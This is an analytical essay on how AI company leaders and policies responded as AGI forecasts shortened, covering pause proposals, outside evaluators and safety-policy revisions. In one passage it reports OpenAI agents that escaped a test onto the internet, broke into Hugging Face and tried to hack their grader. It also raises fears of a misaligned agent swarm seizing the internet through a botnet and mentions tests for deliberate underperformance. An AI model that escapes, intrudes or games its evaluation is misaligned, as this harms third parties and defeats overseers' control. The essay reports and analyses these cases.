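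The first real strain on the pause may come from the mirror ribosome, a machine for making mirror proteins. It could make some medicines cheaper to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would rather nobody built one, but he could accept it if scientists never put it into a cell. John Glass of the Venter Institute, one of the two scientists who led the 2024 warning, told Noema in *The Doomsday Organism* that he can imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

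## What AI company leaders have said as their forecasts shortened

Nobody has yet had to decide about mirror bacteria with success only a year or two away. Several leaders of AI companies believe they are about that close to AI that could do comparable harm, and they have often discussed in public what to do about it. These are some of their statements in order:

| Date | Speaker | How near | Own plans | Wanted from others |
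|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | No date | Release stronger models step by step | Perhaps a later agreement on how fast to add computing power |
| February 2025 | Sergey Brin, Google | "Final race" under way | Staff to work about 60 hours a week | Nothing |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | About even odds by 2030 | Keep building | Would favour a pause if everyone joined |
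| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Possibly one to two years | Keep building | The same, but thought it impossible in practice |
| July 2026 | Altman | No date | Perhaps slow down voluntarily | The same from other developers |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Dangerous swarms of AI agents in 6 to 12 months | Admit outside evaluators | Democracies to slow down together, by no more than their lead over China |
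| September 2026 | Altman | No date | Admit outside evaluators | National safety rules, without waiting for them |
| November 2026 | Amodei | AI overtaking people in field after field | Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, and train the next at least six weeks late | A law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| December 2026 | Amodei | No date | No new promise | Would back a pause if China joined and others could verify it |

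### Before September 2026

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, preferred AGI to come early and then improve gradually. He thought developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came sooner, and that a longer wait might let so much unused computing power build up that progress would come in a sudden jump. He left restraint for later, when the leading developers might need to agree on how fast to go.

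Brin, who co-founded Google, wanted the staff building Gemini, Google's main AI model, to work harder. In a February 2025 memo, he recommended that they work 60 hours a week and be in the office at least every weekday. He believed that AGI was near and that Google's rivals were close, so we cannot tell from the memo which belief made him hurry.

Early that year, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that impressed the industry, Amodei argued for holding the new rival back. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. He said this made American limits on chip exports even more important.

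At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined, and Amodei took a similar position. Amodei added that if China could not buy the chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

Days later Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its own next generation without human help. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that superhuman AI could soon do civilisation-scale damage. Yet, as *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) recalled,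 he considered it impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. This is compatible with what he said in Davos, since he would have liked a pause that everyone joined but did not expect that to happen.

By the summer Amodei was less resigned. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow down or suspend their work, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But the company argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front. In late July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help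 pace the automation of AI development.

### The resignation and the essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

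Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced a post in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

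Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted companies to keep training models but improve their abilities more slowly, and thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His main example was the attack by OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. During a test, they had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. They had also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In January he had estimated when AI would become powerful enough to build its own successor, and he was now also estimating when it might cause a disaster.

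The essay proposes a three-step plan, and Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. In that step, Anthropic would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with badges, laptops and much the same access as employees. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. This would not itself slow development, but it would help others see whether Anthropic had slowed down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for the evaluators, are effective only because the government can punish the bank.

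In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so Amodei asked for an American antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that Europe had nobody to ask for one.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

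Amodei wrote that until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If the lead were eight months, for example, American companies could delay by eight months in total, less than the year or two he hoped to gain. The rest would have to come from China's cooperation or from measures that lengthened the lead. That may be why Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, followed the essay with a call to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. She also asked for a national law under which the government would test frontier models and could block unsafe ones.

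### Who agreed and who did not

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China seemed to be having similar second thoughts.

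*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply, in which he said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. He promised to admit evaluators too, and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Over the next few days he added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety. He expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because precautions are expensive. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) quotes his view that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies "should justify recklessness".

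Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. The head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, advised those companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were raising fears about things that would not happen.

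Some company scientists went further than their employers. On 28 September, 22 researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI compresses years of progress into months. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and a vice-president of Meta. They forecast that within two years AI could do most of the complex AI research projects that now take people months (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*). At Anthropic, the share of research tasks that AI finished with people only supervising had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. The researchers wanted governments to place supervisors inside companies and to be able to make a company reduce or pause its work if it failed to meet safety standards.

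Amodei has remained ambivalent about a full pause. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he still called pausing infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. That condition addresses only the first reason. A worldwide freeze would delay cures for diseases just as an American one would, so he must think the extra safety would be worth the delay, at least for a while.

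### Were they really alarmed?

If the leaders were sincerely alarmed, they should have sounded at least as worried in private as in public. Coxon's account supports this, since he wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while he hears the same people express fear. It was also odd for Hubinger to volunteer, shortly before Anthropic sold shares, that the company had no plan. Internal messages from before September would be better evidence than either statement.

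Leaders who are sincere should also be willing to give something up. Altman postponed a share sale that might have been very large, but a company can have other reasons to wait. Amodei did not postpone Anthropic's, and Karpf took this as a sign that Amodei was not worried enough. Selling shares brings in owners who expect growth, although it does not make a model more dangerous.

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that Amodei's measures are proportionate to the fears behind them. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. When Amodei promised in November to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei calls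 the wait an experiment and a small first step.

Sincerity is not much of a defence, because a leader who goes ahead while believing there is a 10% chance of extinction is more reckless than one who made the figure up. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticises Anthropic for warning of the danger while racing ahead.

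### Money, staff and favourable rules

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. This motive explains the forecasts better than it explains the September essay, because saying that powerful AI is near would be enough to impress investors, while calling for a slowdown delays revenue. It does not explain Brin's memo, which he wrote for his own staff.

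Share prices, the obvious check, don't settle much. AI-related shares fell in the week of the September calls, according to 中财网's *AI巨头紧急联合预警* (2026), a brief Chinese market report. But the companies it mentions make chips or run data centres, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public. Anthropic had done so by 30 November, when it announced the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They had dipped below their original price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a recovery. Still, investors would probably not have bought the shares if they had expected the two measures to cost Anthropic much.

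Amodei says openly that attracting staff is part of his strategy. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A recruiting advantage is therefore no evidence of insincerity. We would learn more from seeing whether he would keep a practice that drove staff away.

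A harsher criticism is that the leaders want rules that protect them from competition. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. None of the three steps in the essay singles out open models, which anyone can download. But a law that lets the government block unsafe models could affect open models most, because nobody can recall them after release.

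One could test this criticism by looking at which companies the rules would burden. Embedded evaluators and speed limits apply to companies at the frontier, so most small firms would escape them, but a firm trying to catch up would have to accept them as it neared the frontier. Altman, Musk and Hassabis would also benefit from rules that keep newcomers out, so their support doesn't count against the criticism. Better evidence against it would be a company supporting a rule that hurt it more than its rivals.

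David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a different test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they regulate) or an election-season trick. A company that slows down alone, to its real disadvantage, is probably not just after favourable rules. But refusing doesn't prove that a company is after them, because it might honestly believe that slowing down would only hand the lead to somebody less careful.

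### How much was a response to pressure?

The timing suggests that public pressure mattered. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's posts and less than two months before the congressional elections. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Mok thought the leaders' messages on 12 September looked almost coordinated.

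But Anthropic's call in June, Altman's remark in July and the employees' petition all came before Coxon resigned. OpenAI had also supported working out internationally when development should slow or stop, in a long statement on safety rules it posted a few days before Amodei's essay. If the leaders had only wanted to get through the election, they could have dropped the subject afterwards, but Amodei returned to it four weeks later with a more detailed proposal for legislation. Pressure probably explains why so many of them spoke on the same Saturday. It explains less well why they wanted to slow down, although people were already worried about AI before Coxon resigned.

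### The same forecast, opposite advice

Brin and Hassabis worked for the same company, and both thought AGI might arrive this decade. Brin asked for longer hours, while Hassabis said eleven months later that he would like a pause if everyone joined. The leaders with the shortest forecasts did not always want the most restraint. In January, Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did but was no keener to pause.

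Amodei's change of mind between January and September is more informative because it involves the same person at the same company. In January he thought AI might build its successors in one to two years and that slowing down was impossible. By September he thought AI had begun to do this and that slowing down was necessary. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling the rate of progress a warning sign. This is consistent with developers becoming more careful as a breakthrough nears, but the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's move into the lead also happened between January and September and could also have changed his mind.

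The speakers' focus seems to matter more than their dates. Brin and Trump spoke about winning, while Amodei in September spoke mainly about what the technology itself might do. But even he came back to the rival when he had to say how far to slow down. He hoped for an extra year or two, and the steps Anthropic promised to take regardless of what its rivals did were modest by comparison. It promised evaluators in September, then in November the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The larger steps all depended on other companies or on China.

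In the models with a shared disaster, a developer can sincerely promise to stop if its rival does. But a leader who never means to stop can make the same promise, and won't have to act on it as long as the rival keeps going. The promise is more believable if the leader also tries to get the rival to stop. Evaluators who can confirm that a company has slowed down help with that, and the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China in September helps a little. Keeping advanced chips from China is harder to judge. It would give American companies more time to slow down, but it could also convince the Chinese government that those companies mean to win.

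## What AI companies have done as their forecasts shortened

A company's written rules are a useful check on what its leaders say, because the company often writes those rules before it knows whether it will be ahead of or behind its competitors when the rules apply.

### Promises that depend on a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

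In most race models, developers hurry when they and a close rival are both near a breakthrough. OpenAI promised to stop competing in that situation, and in 2023 it cited the promise as one of the ways it had tried to give itself the right incentives.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met its charter's conditions for it to stop competing. The closest case was in September 2026, when Anthropic was ahead, Amodei thought AI had begun to build its successors, and Altman agreed with him that development had to slow down. Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but OpenAI kept competing. It may have thought that Anthropic was not careful enough, or that AGI was more than two years away. The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which requires more than being good at AI research. OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions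 are met, and it would have to decide when it had the most to lose by admitting a rival's success.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists new commitments for OpenAI but leaves out the charter's promise. Desmarais (2026) pointed out the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but he did not say what would trigger one or give a date. He also promised to be open about why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain why this one was left out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

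In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company tests for severe dangers, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Its condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a system that helps people make weapons, a second such system may add little to the danger. The shared loss cancels out similarly in Tan's model. OpenAI has not announced any adjustment, so it has apparently not used the clause.

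In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The government had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company might be unable to achieve the strongest security alone.

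The trouble with the laboratory studies shows that rapid progress can reduce caution without anyone choosing to be careless. If a study takes nine months and a new model comes out every four months, for example, the company always relies on evidence about a model it has already replaced.

The argument about rivals is harder to accept as a reason for acting in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace. Anthropic concedes there that this "has not yet arisen". It must therefore have given up the promise because it expected to need the freedom later.

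It replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong precautions | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
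| A rival has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless rival is close | Nothing specific |

A self-interested developer in the race models would also take precautions when it had a safe lead or careful rivals. When a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

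### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic decided, based on what it expected to happen, that its safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applied. Anthropic meets this threshold if AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. The second test also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

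*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies a model), it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models".

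Acting on a forecast is more careful than waiting for tests, because by the time tests show that progress has sped up, the research behind the speedup is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up.

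The earlier figures were also close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

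At the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including those from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous goals, and reports that outsiders will review. None of these steps requires it to slow down. Anthropic has promised to delay only if it clearly has no close rival, or if it has strong evidence that every close rival takes strong precautions. Amodei wrote later that month that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition probably does not hold. The second would be hard to establish because it covers every close rival. Expecting faster progress led Anthropic to plan closer supervision of its research, but its promise to delay probably left it free to continue while it had close rivals that might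 be careless.

### Shorter tests and the pause on Astra

In 2025 The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 came out in 2023. OpenAI's April 2025 framework may partly explain this. In it, the company wrote that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up with "this faster cadence". It said experts would still investigate some questions in depth.

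Faster tests are not necessarily worse, but automated tests mostly find the problems that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that it fitted testing into its release schedule, when putting safety first would have meant setting the schedule to allow the time testing needed.

OpenAI also changed what it tested, which a count of days spent testing would not show. Fortune reported that the new framework no longer required OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation. The company also started developing tests for other dangers, such as models that deliberately perform badly to hide what they can do.

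In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval between tests to six months. It said the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees who could steal a model did not much affect the dangers in question. Both explanations are plausible, but a company about to release a model has an incentive to find reasons to loosen its own rules.

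OpenAI did follow a rule to its own disadvantage in the case of Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the new model. A model with this ability could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against such a model during development, not just before release.

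The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It took these steps without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous or for rivals to do the same.

Berkowitz said this slowed Astra's development. The slowdown was limited because work that met the new requirements could continue. In October Chandra and colleagues published results from a physics test of GPT-6 Astra, and by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The pause may have delayed the first release by some weeks, but probably not much more.

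A test result prompted the pause, so the pause is good evidence that a company can become more careful when it sees a danger in its own model, but weaker evidence about the effect of forecasts. OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face. The company stressed that Astra had not been involved, but another attack so soon would have done OpenAI great damage.

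### Before and after September 2026

The September calls for a slowdown allow a rough comparison:

| | Before 12 September 2026 | By 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports | METR staff also worked inside Anthropic |
| Delays | OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra | Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's estimate of its acceleration | Less than double | Expected to reach double |
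| Anthropic's plans for a policy on pace | No date | Due by 15 January 2027 |

Anthropic took just under five weeks to deliver the access it had promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that it had begun to give a METR team much the same access as employees. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

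The redactions don't weaken the arrangement much, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on anything it had to leave out. An evaluator could still confirm that a company had slowed down without revealing the company's methods. An evaluator would be much more useful if it worked inside several companies, since each company needs to know about all of its rivals. We have less evidence about OpenAI, which promised the same access in September.

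Anthropic gave up the most by delaying training. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No security incident had prompted the delay, and he was prepared to extend it. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

A six-week delay looks smaller when compared with the acceleration Anthropic expects. At double speed, a year's worth of normal progress takes six months. A six-week delay would extend that to about seven and a half months, which is still much faster than before. This calculation assumes that all progress stops during the delay, but Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has.

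Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier. If the pause began after that, it will affect Anthropic little until its next model is ready.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The company wanted the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. Its policy on the pace of AI development is still only a plan, set out in a roadmap of 19 October that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes.

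Staffing would be another useful measure if companies published regular figures. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. His statement doesn't show whether that fraction is rising or falling.

Twelve weeks is too short to show whether the companies have slowed down. The models they released in the autumn were probably well advanced by September, and a decision to train more slowly would not affect releases until 2027. Capital spending takes even longer to change. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, some of it on leases of up to 30 years. A company that decided in September to slow down would still have to pay for data centres it ordered in the spring.

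Three months is long enough to see whether companies kept promises they could fulfil quickly. Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. It will be harder to judge whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, because outsiders cannot easily see when such research begins, though METR's staff could check.

### The obstacles to slowing down together

Any company is free to slow down alone, as ABC News noted in September, but none wants to fall behind its rivals, and the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. If the companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but doing so may break competition law.

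On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers considered the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down to be an illegal agreement. The case is difficult because agreeing with an essay is not obviously the same as making a deal, and the leaders also disagreed about much of what should happen next.

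Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI can test for longer or admit evaluators without consulting anyone, but a common limit on how fast models improve would be an agreement between competitors. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. That guidance might be enough for companies to share test results, though probably not to agree on a common limit.

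Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from promising to stop if a rival does, which is the most useful kind of promise in the models where a disaster harms all developers. A lawyer might advise a company against announcing, "We will slow down if you do," because it sounds like an invitation to restrict competition.

The legal risk does not explain why companies do so little on their own. Berkowitz observed that Anthropic had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile. In February it would not promise to pause while others continued, yet by the end of November it had delayed a model without waiting for other companies. These decisions are compatible, since a six-week delay is easier for a company to accept than an open-ended pause. But the delay also shows that Anthropic could slow down somewhat despite competition.

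### Testimony from departing staff

Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives when he resigned in September. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called its culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's job let him see closely how OpenAI tested its models. The pause on Astra supports the company's reply but does not refute him, because a company can respond quickly to an alarming test result and still give its staff too little time for testing.

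People who resign in protest are not typical employees. Satisfied employees usually stay and say nothing in public, though those who stay also have salaries and shares to protect. Hubinger was still at Anthropic and had more to lose, so his agreement with much of what Coxon wrote is more informative than another resignation would have been.

Two resignations cannot show that caution declined as forecasts shortened. Showing a decline would require comparable accounts from several years, preferably from people who stayed as well as people who left. Anthropic has made such accounts somewhat easier to collect. Its policy bars it from using employment contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and staff can report suspected breaches of it anonymously. If few people complain under these rules, that is at least weak evidence that things are going well.

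Outsiders criticised Anthropic too. Critics called it "not a safe AI company" in a statement of 18 November, around the time of its stock market debut, The Next Web reported. They included Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited the commitments to pause that the company had dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from people who disagree about much else in AI.

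Amodei answered the substance of this charge in his essay of 30 November. He denied that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He said the aim was to show that responsible practices are possible, and to use competition for staff and customers to spread them. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. But he also acknowledged that the strategy works best when Anthropic is at the front, and that being there speeds up the whole field.

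Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers that a bad trade because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low. He also thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests. The record since February fits that description. Anthropic dropped its strongest commitment, then kept its promise about evaluators and postponed a training run by six weeks. The critics are right that it was still racing, but a company that cared only about winning would not have accepted the delay.

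### Forecasts among the other pressures

Anthropic's judgement in November that it had met the research threshold is the only one of these decisions that clearly came from a forecast. The share offering may explain why the public heard about it. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it hides an important risk from investors, and Anthropic revised the passage twice in 15 days. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The offering seems to have made Anthropic more candid, although share offerings are often blamed for making companies reckless.

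The other decisions have more obvious causes. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals and Anthropic's change of policy in February were responses to actual or expected competition. A test result led to the pause on Astra. Shorter forecasts may have contributed to all of these decisions, though the companies did not give them as a reason, since a company that thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to rewrite its rules about rivals.

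Companies publish some of their safety documents because new laws require them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has done something similar. Companies would have had to publish such documents however soon they expected a breakthrough, so the growing number of safety reports is poor evidence that they have become more cautious.

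The need for revenue is the hardest pressure to separate from the effect of forecasts. In April Altman conceded that OpenAI's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks strange, and attributed it to his belief in a future of universal prosperity. A company buys that much compute only if it expects AI to become very valuable fairly soon. It then needs to release products quickly to pay the bills, even if it later decides that AI will take longer to become that valuable.

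## What happens when short timelines are made public

A company that believes AGI is near may commit to spending heavily on computing power. If it publishes that belief, investors, students choosing a career and officials in other countries may act on it too, even if they never held it themselves. Their responses can speed up or delay AGI's arrival.

### How a forecast can make itself true

Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how expectations affect the development of technologies, often in biotechnology and nanotechnology. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a technology has a market, because investors must keep paying for something that has not yet proved useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) adds that expectations also guide what people work on and make the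 work seem legitimate. Harro van Lente, one of those colleagues, had earlier described how a promise becomes a requirement once funders accept that it is possible. The people who made the promise then have to deliver, and their competitors have to keep up.

Suppose an AI company announces that AGI is four years away, when most people expected ten. Investors put in more money, and researchers leave universities to join the company. Its rivals can't tell whether it has a secret result or just needs funds, so they assume they are behind and raise money too. If AGI requires $400 billion of research, the industry would have taken ten years to develop it at its previous spending of $40 billion a year. If the announcement raises spending to $100 billion a year, development takes four years, as the company forecast.

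A public forecast of AGI can help fulfil itself by attracting investment, but only if money is the main thing missing. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had, the predicted date may pass without a breakthrough and investors may leave. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hopes for a technology often far exceed the results. A forecast can also make AGI arrive later than predicted if it frightens governments into limiting development.

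Claims about a rival can raise money in the same way. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that supporters justify by the need to stay competitive. AI companies also have paying customers to serve, so forecasts are not the only reason for such spending.

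### Two forecasts for 2027

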